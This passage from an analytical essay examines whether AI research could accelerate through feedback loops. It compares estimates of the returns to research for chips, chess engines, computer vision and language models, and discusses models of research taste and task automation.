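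The two sets of results conflict less than the titles suggest. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, the absolute amount that each researcher adds to A is proportional to A^(1−β), which rises over time if β is below one. So if every patent adds the same absolute amount to technology, the equation predicts rising patents per researcher when β is, for example, 0.5. At that value, ideas would still be getting harder to find as Bloom and colleagues define it, and r would be two. If every patent instead adds the same percentage, the rise in patents per researcher would imply a β below zero. Under either assumption, β is much more favourable to acceleration than the economy-wide value of 2.5.

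But it would be rash to rely on either. Companies patent only some of their ideas, and Fort and colleagues warn that the unpatented ones could matter more for growth and be increasingly scarce. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from one another's ideas. Bloom and colleagues would count that as a fall in research productivity, since their measure covers everything between spending and growth. Clancy, in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, a review for the OECD, finds considerable agreement about what the data show, despite intense debate.

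Who is right matters a lot for economic policy. If Bloom and colleagues are right, adding a large number of AI researchers is the obvious remedy for slow growth, but in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, EIG uses the newer findings to ask whether the main constraint is somewhere else. An AI laboratory can measure a gain in algorithmic efficiency directly, before regulation or competition affects its value. The economy-wide β includes the effects of regulation and competition, so it probably overstates how fast research on algorithms gets harder.

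### Population and technology over the long run

The records used so far cover at most a century, during which growth was fairly steady, but over longer periods growth has sped up. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes constant exponential growth as a recent anomaly and regards the acceleration at the Industrial Revolution as unambiguous.

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer assumed that for most of history, population grew until it reached the number of people that existing technology could feed. He also assumed that each person was equally likely to have a useful idea. A larger population would then produce more ideas, which would improve technology and increase the food supply, allowing the population to grow further. If this is right, the percentage growth rate should have risen as the population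 grew. Kremer found that estimates of world population going back a million years fit this pattern until the second half of the twentieth century.

He also compared regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500 the Old World, which started with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. That ordering fits his theory, but it rests on a handful of cases, and the regions differed in climate, crops and animals as well as in size.

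Kremer's loop has the same structure as the software loop, with people in place of AI systems, but it could accelerate with a much lower r. Suppose land accounts for a third of farm output and labour for the rest. Doubling the level of technology then lets the same land feed eight times as many people at the same standard of living, because the additional people also produce food. In the software loop, doubling the level of technology only doubles the workforce. Under these assumptions, Kremer's loop accelerates whenever r is above one-third, so the 0.4 that the table gives for the modern economy would have been enough. Past acceleration therefore shows that a feedback loop can overcome diminishing returns, but not that r was ever above one.

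The evidence for the early period is also poor. There were no counts of the world's population for most of the time since 10,000 BC, so historians reconstruct the figures from very little evidence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that these figures are too unreliable to establish a steady acceleration over thousands of years. Growth may instead have jumped once or a few times, for example with industrialisation, and been roughly exponential in between. Such a jump could have had causes unrelated to population.

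In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues extrapolated accelerating population growth to an infinite population in 2026. Whatever its cause, the acceleration ended. People in richer countries had fewer children, so better technology no longer led to more people. This could happen even if new ideas had not become scarcer.

### Thorstad's argument against the singularity hypothesis

Thorstad gives diminishing research productivity a central place in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). By that hypothesis he means that self-improving AI will undergo a sustained period of accelerating growth in general intelligence, until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His argument from diminishing returns has four steps:

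1. In nearly every field, research productivity eventually falls as researchers use up the easy discoveries. Hardware is no exception, as the 18-fold fall for chips shows.
2. The cause lies in the problems and not in whoever works on them, so AI researchers would face it too.
3. Even a slow decline becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.
4. So the growth of machine intelligence will probably slow, and those who predict otherwise owe strong evidence.

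He argues against Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the premise that Good left unstated. In Jones's equation, the thesis requires λ to be at least as large as β if each generation of AI takes equally long to build.

Chalmers supports the thesis by contrasting Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this evidence comes from a single moment at the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas, so it can't show that the returns stay high. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not design computers. Both objections seem right, and they leave the thesis with almost no support from this example.

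The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. Thorstad specifies in a footnote that diminishing research productivity concerns what fixed research inputs produce. In a feedback loop the inputs grow, and that growth also compounds. Suppose β is 0.2, the value for transistor density in his chip example, λ is 1, and the workforce doubles each time A doubles. After ten doublings, rising difficulty has cut research productivity to a quarter, but the workforce is about a thousand times as large, so progress is 256 times as fast as at the start. With the economy-wide β of 2.5, progress would be about 33,000 times slower than at the start. Returns diminish in both cases, and the argument works only if they diminish steeply. Thorstad notes that Davidson and Roodman include diminishing productivity in their models of explosive growth, and he treats this as a concession. It is better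 read as a sign that the dispute is about the size of β.

This reply defeats the inference but doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Thorstad can answer that an r of 5 for transistors is weak evidence about intelligence, since measured performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. If research ability grows only with the logarithm of efficiency, a large r for efficiency won't keep a feedback loop in intelligence accelerating. A defender of the intelligence explosion can argue instead for a feedback loop in the quantity of AI labour, where efficiency is the right unit, but then has to explain why more researchers of the same ability would be enough.

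He is also right that a trend can stop. Transistor density kept its low β through 21 doublings, a long period in the history of computing, yet most of the forecasters he cites expect Moore's law to end this decade or believe it already has, as transistors approach the size of atoms. Researchers could not predict such a limit from a constant r measured over past doublings. His demand for positive evidence also remains reasonable, although estimates of r for chess, computer vision and language models address it more directly than the history of corn or chips does.

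## Estimates of the returns to software and AI research

Several groups have tried to estimate r for software directly, using algorithmic efficiency as the measure of output. Most of their central estimates are above one, but nearly all the uncertainty ranges include values below one.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

On a balanced growth path, efficiency grows r times as fast as research effort, so the simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort. Eth and Davidson's Forethought report applies this to algorithms in general, inside and outside AI. The median family of algorithms improved by 28 per cent a year on problems with large datasets. Eth and Davidson had no direct count of researchers, so they used American data on programming employment, which rose about 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and on bachelor's degrees in computer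 science, which rose about 25-fold. This is growth of roughly 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4.

Eth and Davidson warn against relying on this figure. The median is sensitive to which algorithm families are sampled, because close to half of them hardly improved at all. With a few more of those in the sample, the median, and therefore r, would have been close to zero.

Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort also gives r only on a balanced growth path. If a team never grows but keeps making discoveries, efficiency rises while the growth rate of effort is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r. More generally, the ratio is too high whenever efficiency is growing faster than the growth in effort could sustain.

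### A chess engine with good records

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found a case where this error is large. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose developers record how much each new version improves its rating. Erdil and his co-authors used the rating increase that Stockfish gets from extra computing time to convert its gains from 2013 to 2024 into efficiency, with about 99 Elo points equal to one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day to check whether proposed changes made the program stronger.

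Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and the number of tests by 23 per cent, so the simple ratio is 2.4. The 255 measurements of efficiency are also enough to fit Jones's whole equation, with an allowance for random jumps like the one in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a small neural network to evaluate positions. The fit gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). At that r, 23 per cent more tests each year can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 per cent. If the fitted equation is right, Stockfish was improving at nearly three times its sustainable rate, and the simple ratio overstates the returns because it includes fast early growth that could not last.

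An r of 0.83 is only a little more than one standard error below one, so it doesn't rule out acceleration. Epoch AI gives it more weight than its estimates for other fields because the data are much better. Applying it to AI researchers is a problem, though, because the input is a count of tests, and tests use compute. The estimate may therefore measure the returns to running extra experiments more than the returns to employing extra researchers, and the software loop adds only researchers.

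### Fields with a single growth rate

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years. They measured effort by the number of different authors who published in each field. One growth rate cannot determine both λ and β, so they started from a broad range of possible values and gave more weight to those that fitted the data. Before using any data, they gave r a 90 per cent probability of lying between 0.03 and 37.5.

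The resulting medians are 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. SAT solvers are programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best way to allocate resources under fixed constraints.

Only SAT solvers have a 90 per cent interval for returns to research that is entirely above one, and nobody measured their efficiency growth directly. Erdil and colleagues assumed that their efficiency doubled every two years, because a study had credited algorithms with at least as much impact as hardware, which doubles every two years under Moore's law.

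The medians also stay fairly close to the simple ratio, and for computer vision the two are almost identical, at 1.44 and 1.45. A single average growth rate would not reveal whether efficiency in computer vision was growing faster than researchers could sustain, as it apparently was in chess. Another reason for doubt is that the median λ is above one in all four fields. This would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, while Jones's model assumes the opposite. The hope is that the errors in λ and β largely cancel when one is divided by the other.

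### From computer vision to AI research as a whole

Eth and Davidson use the computer vision estimate as a starting point for AI software in general. They argue that it leaves out techniques applied after the main training run and improvements in what systems can do, and that accounting for each might raise r by up to a factor of two. Their best guess is that r is about 1 to 4. For a scenario in which compute stops growing, they lower this to about 0.5 to 2, because some past progress may have come from having more chips for experiments.

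Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, puts a number on each adjustment.

| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Start from training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Double it, because more efficient training also buys abler systems | 2.8 |
| Raise it for techniques applied after the main training run | 4 |
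| Lower it by a quarter, because compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Lower it again, because researchers no longer get larger hardware on which to find new algorithms | 1.7 |
| Lower it for easy gains used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden got the range of 0.4 to 3.6 by dividing and multiplying the final figure by three. The range is based on their judgement and is not a statistical interval.

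Their figure of 1.2 is r, as defined here, multiplied by 0.5, because they treat research effort as a combination of labour and compute in which 1 per cent more labour adds 0.5 per cent to effort. This makes r itself 2.4. But when compute is fixed and only labour grows, the product must exceed one, so 1.2 is the right number to compare with the threshold.

The adjustments nearly cancel out, which makes the end result look more secure than it is. Without the doubling for more capable systems, the same steps give about 0.6. Davidson and Houlden include a check that counts only the cost of running models and ignores any gain in ability. The check gives a value between 1 and 2, and they conclude that acceleration still seems fairly likely. But it omits the three downward adjustments in the table, which would lower the value to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends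 heavily on how many extra copies a gain in ability is worth, which Tadepalli has estimated separately.

### Two estimates for language models

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025, estimated r for language models in two ways. The first measured effort by the number of published papers on deep learning and language processing, and gave an r of 1.89. They describe the 90 per cent interval for this estimate as lying above one. The same method gave 1.26 for computer vision.

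They then looked at what OpenAI put into research after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. To combine rates this large, they took the natural logarithm of each, which gave 1.3 for compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for efficiency.

Ho and Whitfill weight compute and labour by their shares of research spending, because in a competitive market an input's share of spending should equal its elasticity. OpenAI's 2024 budget suggests that compute's share was between 59 and 75 per cent, and they use 67 per cent. Research effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.96.

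The estimate of r for the same technology is 1.89 when research input is measured by papers and 0.96 when it is measured by OpenAI's staff and chips. Ho and Whitfill add that if compute for experiments stopped growing, only labour, which makes up a third of the research effort, could still grow. All their estimates would then fall to about a third of their current values, below the threshold.

Davidson and Houlden subtract only a quarter for the same problem. They argue that the most important experiments are about as large as a leading model's training run, and because those runs keep growing, more chips have not let researchers do more of these experiments. If Ho and Whitfill's reduction replaces theirs, the final figure in the table of adjustments is about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

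The next table puts the estimates in order. The rows marked "compute fixed" allow for experimental compute that no longer grows.

| Field | Measure of effort | Estimate | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithms in general | Programming jobs, degrees | 4 | none given | Eth and Davidson |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |
| AI software | Judgement | none given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
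| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | above 1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | wide | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI software, compute fixed | Judgement | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
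| AI software, compute fixed | Judgement | none given | 0.5–2 | Eth and Davidson |
| **Threshold for acceleration** | | **1** | | |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 | none given | Ho and Whitfill |
| Chess | Tests | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Language models, compute fixed | Papers | 0.6 | none given | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, compute fixed | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.3 | none given | Ho and Whitfill |

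The fourteen estimates are not all independent. Forethought's figures for AI software start from the computer vision estimate, and Ho and Whitfill use the statistical method of the 2024 paper, which Ho co-wrote.

### How fast does AI software improve?

Every estimate in the table depends on a figure for how fast efficiency grows. For language models, the usual source is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95 per cent interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, equivalent to a 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold improvement a year.

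This covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model, find better ways to prompt it, and connect it to tools. On particular tasks, one such technique can improve performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would. Eth and Davidson's doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year, includes some of these gains.

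The cost of running a model has fallen faster still. For models of equal performance, the amount of text a dollar buys has doubled about every 3.6 months since late 2021, or tenfold a year. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. Davidson and Houlden also convert gains in ability into extra copies, and estimate a doubling every three months, or 16-fold a year.

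With OpenAI's staff and compute as the measure of effort, these figures lead to very different values of r.

| What counts as progress | Improvement per year | r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.9 (0.5 to 1.6) |
| Pretraining and later techniques | 4-fold | 1.2 |
| Price of running a model | 10-fold | 2.0 |
| Software in units of AI labour | 16-fold | 2.4 |

On these inputs, r exceeds one if software improves more than about 3.2-fold a year. If only labour, which makes up a third of the effort, keeps growing, software would have to improve more than thirtyfold a year, so even the 16-fold figure would not be enough.

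I would not call any of these three figures the true numerator. The pretraining figure has the best evidence, but it leaves out the cost of running AI researchers. The price of running a model is more relevant to the feedback loop, but it also reflects changes unrelated to algorithms. The 16-fold figure depends on an assumption about how many copies of a weaker system a more capable one is worth.

 

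Estimates depend on the method used, even within one field. OpenAI fixed a level of accuracy in image recognition and found that the compute needed to reach it halved every 16 months. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to many image recognition systems and got a halving time of nine months. Using 16 months instead of nine lowers the estimated returns in computer vision from 1.4 to about 0.8. There may be no single yearly rate, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the measured gains depend on how much compute a model uses.

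### Who counts as a researcher?

Counts of papers and authors measure research effort poorly, though they are easy to make. Much of the work in AI consists of training models and fixing code, and a company may publish none of it. A count limited to one field also misses ideas from neighbouring fields. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses residual connections, which carry information past a layer of the network. Ho and Whitfill trace these connections to computer vision, and a count of language papers would leave out that field's researchers.

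Counting a laboratory's own staff and chips solves some of these problems, but it leaves out the outside research that its staff read. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. If so, including it would lower the estimated growth rate of effort and raise r. For example, if effort grew at 0.8 a year instead of 1.15, r would be 1.4 instead of 0.96. It is hard to say how much outside research to include, because some academic ideas may not work on models as large as the leading companies' models.

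The same bias can affect any young field. Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count, such as people working on leading chess engines, often starts from a very low base and so grows much faster than a broad one, such as everyone who writes game-playing programs. A narrow count therefore tends to give a low r and a broad count a high one, and the data are rarely good enough to show which count fits better.

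### Inputs that grow together

Even perfect figures for OpenAI's staff, compute and efficiency would not show how much of the progress came from people and how much from chips, because both grew rapidly at the same time. Economists call this an identification problem, since several explanations fit the same data equally well. The table below applies different weights to the growth rates that Ho and Whitfill use.

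| Extra effort from 1% more labour | Growth of effort | r | r × labour's weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (compute adds nothing) | 0.85 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5% | 1.08 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.33% | 1.15 | 0.96 | 0.3 |
| 0% (labour adds nothing) | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0 |

Every row fits the historical growth rates exactly. While both inputs keep growing, r differs little between rows, so it hardly matters which one is right. On a fixed stock of chips, whether progress accelerates depends on the value in the last column, which ranges from zero to 1.3. Better measurements of past growth cannot narrow that range. The only basis for choosing a row is Ho and Whitfill's assumption that spending shares reveal the weights, but companies racing to expand may not spend in the proportions that a textbook market would produce.

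It is also hard to estimate λ and β separately when research effort and technology grow together. For the American economy, the correlation between productivity and Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this makes 67 years of data only about as informative as three for separating the two parameters. Their fit gives an r of about 0.25, close to the original 0.3, but this assumes that more research speeds up progress. The data provide only weak evidence for that assumption, since the fit is not significantly better than one in which research effort has no effect.

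This objection is basic, because any two quantities that grow exponentially have a ratio of growth rates. Dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by that of house prices would also produce a number, and nothing in the calculation would show that it was meaningless. The evidence from chess is stronger, because the number of tests rose and fell enough to show a statistically significant link with progress. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data, it predicted the rest slightly better than a model without the link.

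Even a clear link between research effort and progress need not be causal. People may put more effort into a field because it looks promising, so progress may lead to more research as well as result from it. Economists usually deal with this by finding a factor that changes the amount of research but affects progress only through research. Erdil and colleagues looked for such a factor in computer chess and did not find a convincing one.

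### Why r may fall

All these estimates describe the past, while the explosion condition depends on the value of r when AI systems take over the research. Eth and Davidson expect r to be lower by then. It must reach zero at the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, but nobody knows whether it will fall gradually or only near that limit.

Davidson and Houlden assume that each doubling of software efficiency lowers r by the same amount. They place the limit on efficiency roughly ten orders of magnitude above current software and expect three of those before 2030, which lowers their estimate of r from 1.7 to 1.2. Under the same assumption, if the feedback loop starts when r is 1.2, r falls to 1 after a sixth of the remaining doublings. Progress would then begin to slow, with most of the possible improvements still to come.

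They admit that this could be wrong in either direction. Returns might not fall until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or they might fall much sooner because the remaining improvements need enormous experiments. One argument for an early fall is that most other fields have a lower r than software, so software's r may drop towards theirs as it matures. Another is that AI systems will presumably speed up research before they can do all of it, and those earlier systems will find many of the easy improvements.

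The existing data can't settle whether r declines over time, because for most fields they consist of one average growth rate. An r that fell from 2 to 1 over ten years could produce the same average as a constant r between those values. To detect a decline, researchers would need repeated measurements of both efficiency and effort, like those available for Stockfish.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

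Ho and Whitfill think that further statistical work on the existing records would add little, and they propose experiments instead. The most useful of these addresses the identification problem. A laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and compare how many software improvements each group finds. Because the assignment is random, neither hiring nor the promise of a project could explain a systematic difference between the groups. If researchers with ten times the compute found only slightly more improvements than the others, labour's weight would be high, near the top row of the table above. If they found nearly ten times as many, it would be close to zero. However, the result would apply to the present ratio of people to chips and might not hold with a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same hardware.

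Another proposal is to test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could learn most of what they need from small experiments, and a fixed stock of chips would hold them back less. The results would also help measure research effort, because they would show how much of the academic work on small models is useful to the leading companies. However, testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, which only a few companies can afford.

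Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new datasets, and see which change accounts for more of the gain. If most of the gain came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider a software intelligence explosion less likely but still possible, since AI systems can filter and check data and write new training problems.

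Some evidence may be available without experiments. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether the important software advances came mainly from the laboratories with the most compute, or repeatedly from the same few researchers. The first pattern would suggest that progress depends on compute, and the second that it depends on unusual talent, which many average AI researchers might not supply.

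## Whether more copies can replace better researchers

Davidson and Houlden's case for acceleration depends on treating a gain in ability as equivalent to extra copies. Jones's equation allows this because it adds all research labour, weak or strong, into a single total. Eth and Davidson's report for Forethought does the same when it measures effort by the number of people in a field.

Tadepalli argues that if research labour is a single total, then enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls this implausible. Setting λ below one doesn't avoid this conclusion, because each extra student then adds less than the last but their combined contribution still has no limit.

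This argument appeals to intuition, and how convincing it is depends on the work and on who is being copied. A thousand students could probably test a thousand settings for a training run faster than Radford could, but it is much harder to believe that they would have come up with the research programme behind GPT. Eth and Davidson start from AI systems that can already do every research task, so their copies are more like Radford than like students. The question is then whether a million Radfords could do what one much better researcher could. Until AI systems can do every research task, Tadepalli's objection about the students applies as stated.

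### An exchange rate between ability and numbers

One solution is to keep the single total but give abler systems more weight. Cunningham and colleagues count AI researchers as:

N = K × C^γ

K is the inference compute that runs the AI researchers, C is their capability (the exponential of the ECI score), and γ (gamma) sets how much their capability counts relative to their number. Cunningham and colleagues put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3, based on a 2023 Epoch AI study of how far extra inference compute can make up for less training compute.

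At those values, raising a model's ECI score by one point is equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. One copy of the newer model would therefore be equivalent to between 11 and 120 copies of the older one.

The same formula gives a rough check on Davidson and Houlden, who doubled their estimate of r because more efficient training also produces more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points if the laboratory uses the gain to train a better model. That is equivalent to having two to four times as many copies. So ability contributes at least as much as the doubling in copies that L = CA assumes, and Davidson and Houlden's adjustment looks reasonable.

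But AI labour is only one part of research effort. Given their other estimates, Cunningham and colleagues find that progress accelerates only if one more ECI point raises total research effort by at least 15 per cent. In their formula, the increase equals γ times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. If γ is 0.3, that share has to be about half. If γ is 0.15, even spending the whole budget on running AI researchers would fall just short. They think AI researchers' share of spending is still low.

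None of these figures is reliable. The estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is out of date. The formula also still implies that enough copies of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can equal any later model, which was the original problem. Cunningham and colleagues don't claim to know the true formula, because it depends on two things nobody understands well, "the returns to intelligence" and how AI systems differ from people. They would prefer to measure directly how much research effort rises when a better model arrives.

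### Research taste

The AI Futures Model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), divides AI research into coding and "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from their results. AI systems that code well let a laboratory set up experiments faster, and those with good research taste let it learn more from each one.

The model has three stages. First, AI systems become able to replace a laboratory's entire coding staff. Then their research taste matches that of the best human researcher, and they can do all of the research. Finally, their taste exceeds the human range. The model's creators expect better taste to be the main cause of a software intelligence explosion, if one happens.

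In the equations, research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the laboratory completes experiments. If that rate is fixed and taste rises in proportion to A^m, the proportional growth rate of A varies as A^(m−β), so progress accelerates if m exceeds β. This is the condition from Jones's equation with m in place of λ, and it doesn't depend on the number of copies. The model's creators call the result a "taste-only singularity".

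The model gives the median human researcher a taste of 1 and the best researcher in a thousand a taste of 3.7. If β is 0.5, taste alone can keep progress accelerating only if it improves by at least 41 per cent with each doubling of efficiency. AI systems would therefore have to get from 1 to 3.7 within just under four doublings, or about a fourteenfold gain in efficiency. If that took a hundredfold gain, taste would be improving too slowly.

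Nobody has measured how quickly taste improves with efficiency, and the model's creators say that many of their parameter values are intuitive guesses. They also have to extend the scale beyond the best human researcher, where there is nothing to measure yet.

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark provides some evidence about the research taste of current systems. A model compares proposals for AI safety research and predicts which ones experienced researchers prefer. Guessing would be right half the time. The best model, Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Almost none of the other models did clearly better than guessing.

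If 13 judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them is right 77 per cent of the time. Thirteen copies of Fable 5 would then match a human researcher. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and voting doesn't correct a shared mistake. Anthropic found some evidence that when two proposals respond to the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. On 74 pairs in which the proposals responded to different questions, Fable 5 was right 69 per cent of the time. More copies of the same judge would repeat this bias, which a better judge would avoid.

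TASTE measures agreement with researchers, so a system with better taste than theirs could score badly. Cunningham and colleagues cite a more favourable comparison, also from Anthropic, in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025. How good current systems look therefore depends a lot on which decisions one tests.

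### Dividing research into tasks

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones offer a different solution, modelling the economy as a large set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Tadepalli applies their approach to AI research. If a system can't do a task, more copies of it won't help with that task. A crowd of students, for example, would do a huge amount of the work they're capable of and leave the rest undone.

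The output lost by leaving it undone depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily more of one kind of work makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, more of one kind can't make up for less of another, just as extra wheels are no use to a car without an engine. If σ is above one, enough of one kind of work can replace another entirely, and the problem with the students returns. Tadepalli assumes a value between zero and one. Tasks that only people can do then limit total output as AI labour becomes abundant, which economists call a Baumol effect.

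Let H be the number of human researchers, X the amount of AI labour in units of one researcher, and p the share of tasks that only people can do. Research effort R is then:

R / H = [ (1−p)^(1/σ) × (X/H)^((σ−1)/σ) + p^(1/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

This holds as long as there is enough AI labour for people to work only on the tasks AI can't do. With less AI labour, people also work on the automated tasks, and R is H + X.

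The exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as X grows. What remains is the most research that a given staff can produce with unlimited AI labour:

R / H = (1/p)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.56. Unlimited AI labour then raises research effort about 6-fold if people have to do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if they have to do a tenth. The next table shows research effort with finite amounts of AI labour, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

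| AI labour, relative to human staff | People needed for half the tasks | For a tenth | For a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 960 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 370 | 134,000 |

When people have to do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research effort by only about a third. But if AI labour stays at 10 times the staff, automating beyond nine-tenths of the tasks brings no further gain, because the same AI labour has to cover more work.

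The limits themselves depend heavily on σ.

| σ | Limit when people do half the tasks | Limit when people do a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.61 | 5.9 | 370 |
| 0.83 | 59 | 760,000 |

At σ = 0, the whole gain comes from people moving to the tasks that still require human labour. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cautiously assumes σ = 0. It still projects that, without full automation, research output will rise 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035 if compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates.

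Tadepalli says nobody has estimated σ for AI research. His value of 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, and similar values come from studies of how well capital replaces labour. The "370-fold" figure is therefore an illustration, and the true one could be 10-fold.

### Why efficiency and capability both have to improve

In Tadepalli's model, better technology does two things. It raises efficiency, meaning the amount of work that a unit of compute does on tasks AI can already perform. It also raises capability, which reduces p. He assumes that AI labour grows in proportion to A^η (eta), while p falls in proportion to A^(−μ) (mu). Acceleration then has two conditions:

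- Efficiency returns: λη/β must be above one.
- Capability returns: λμ/((1−σ)β) must be above one.

The efficiency returns are the familiar r, measured by how little compute models need to run. The capability returns are above one if doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the limit that human tasks place on research. This is easier than it may sound, because at σ = 0.61 the limit doubles whenever the share of tasks that need people falls by 24 per cent. At σ = 0 the share has to fall by half.

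In the long run, the weaker of the two improvements, in efficiency or in capability, limits the pace of research. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the laboratory has a vast AI workforce waiting for people to finish their part, as in the first column of the earlier table. If only capability improves fast enough, an AI workforce that grows too slowly has to cover more and more tasks, as in the table's first row.

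Acceleration before full automation therefore need not be temporary. Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth, since any task left to people would eventually limit growth. In Tadepalli's model, p never reaches zero, but progress can still accelerate indefinitely if p keeps shrinking fast enough. This makes the question easier to study, because researchers can measure the speed of automation today.

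### Inferring automation from the length of tasks

No public list records which AI research tasks AI can do. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. Tadepalli therefore infers p from time horizons.

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. METR measures horizons on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and similar fields. Tadepalli makes four assumptions to get from horizons to automation:

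1. The difficulty of a research task depends only on its length.
2. A model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
3. Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task.
4. Long tasks follow a Pareto distribution. Each time the length doubles, the share of working hours in tasks longer than that falls by the same fraction.

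The fourth assumption allows extrapolation. Tadepalli estimates the Pareto exponent k at 1.31, so each doubling of the time horizon automates 60 per cent of the work that still needs people. If people do half the work now, they will do 20 per cent after one doubling, 8 per cent after two and 3 per cent after three.

Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing in a software intelligence explosion. Software alone would therefore double time horizons about every 285 days and cut the human share of the work by about 69 per cent a year.

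A horizon based on 50 per cent success may seem a low standard for calling a task automated. Tadepalli replies that horizons for 80 per cent success are shorter but have grown at the same rate, and his calculation uses only the growth rate. This reply fails if horizons for a much stricter standard, such as 99 per cent, have grown more slowly.

### Tadepalli's results

With his central values, the capability returns are 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research effort reduces the human share of the work to about 40 per cent of its previous level. This raises the limit on research effort 11-fold, although the limit only needs to double.

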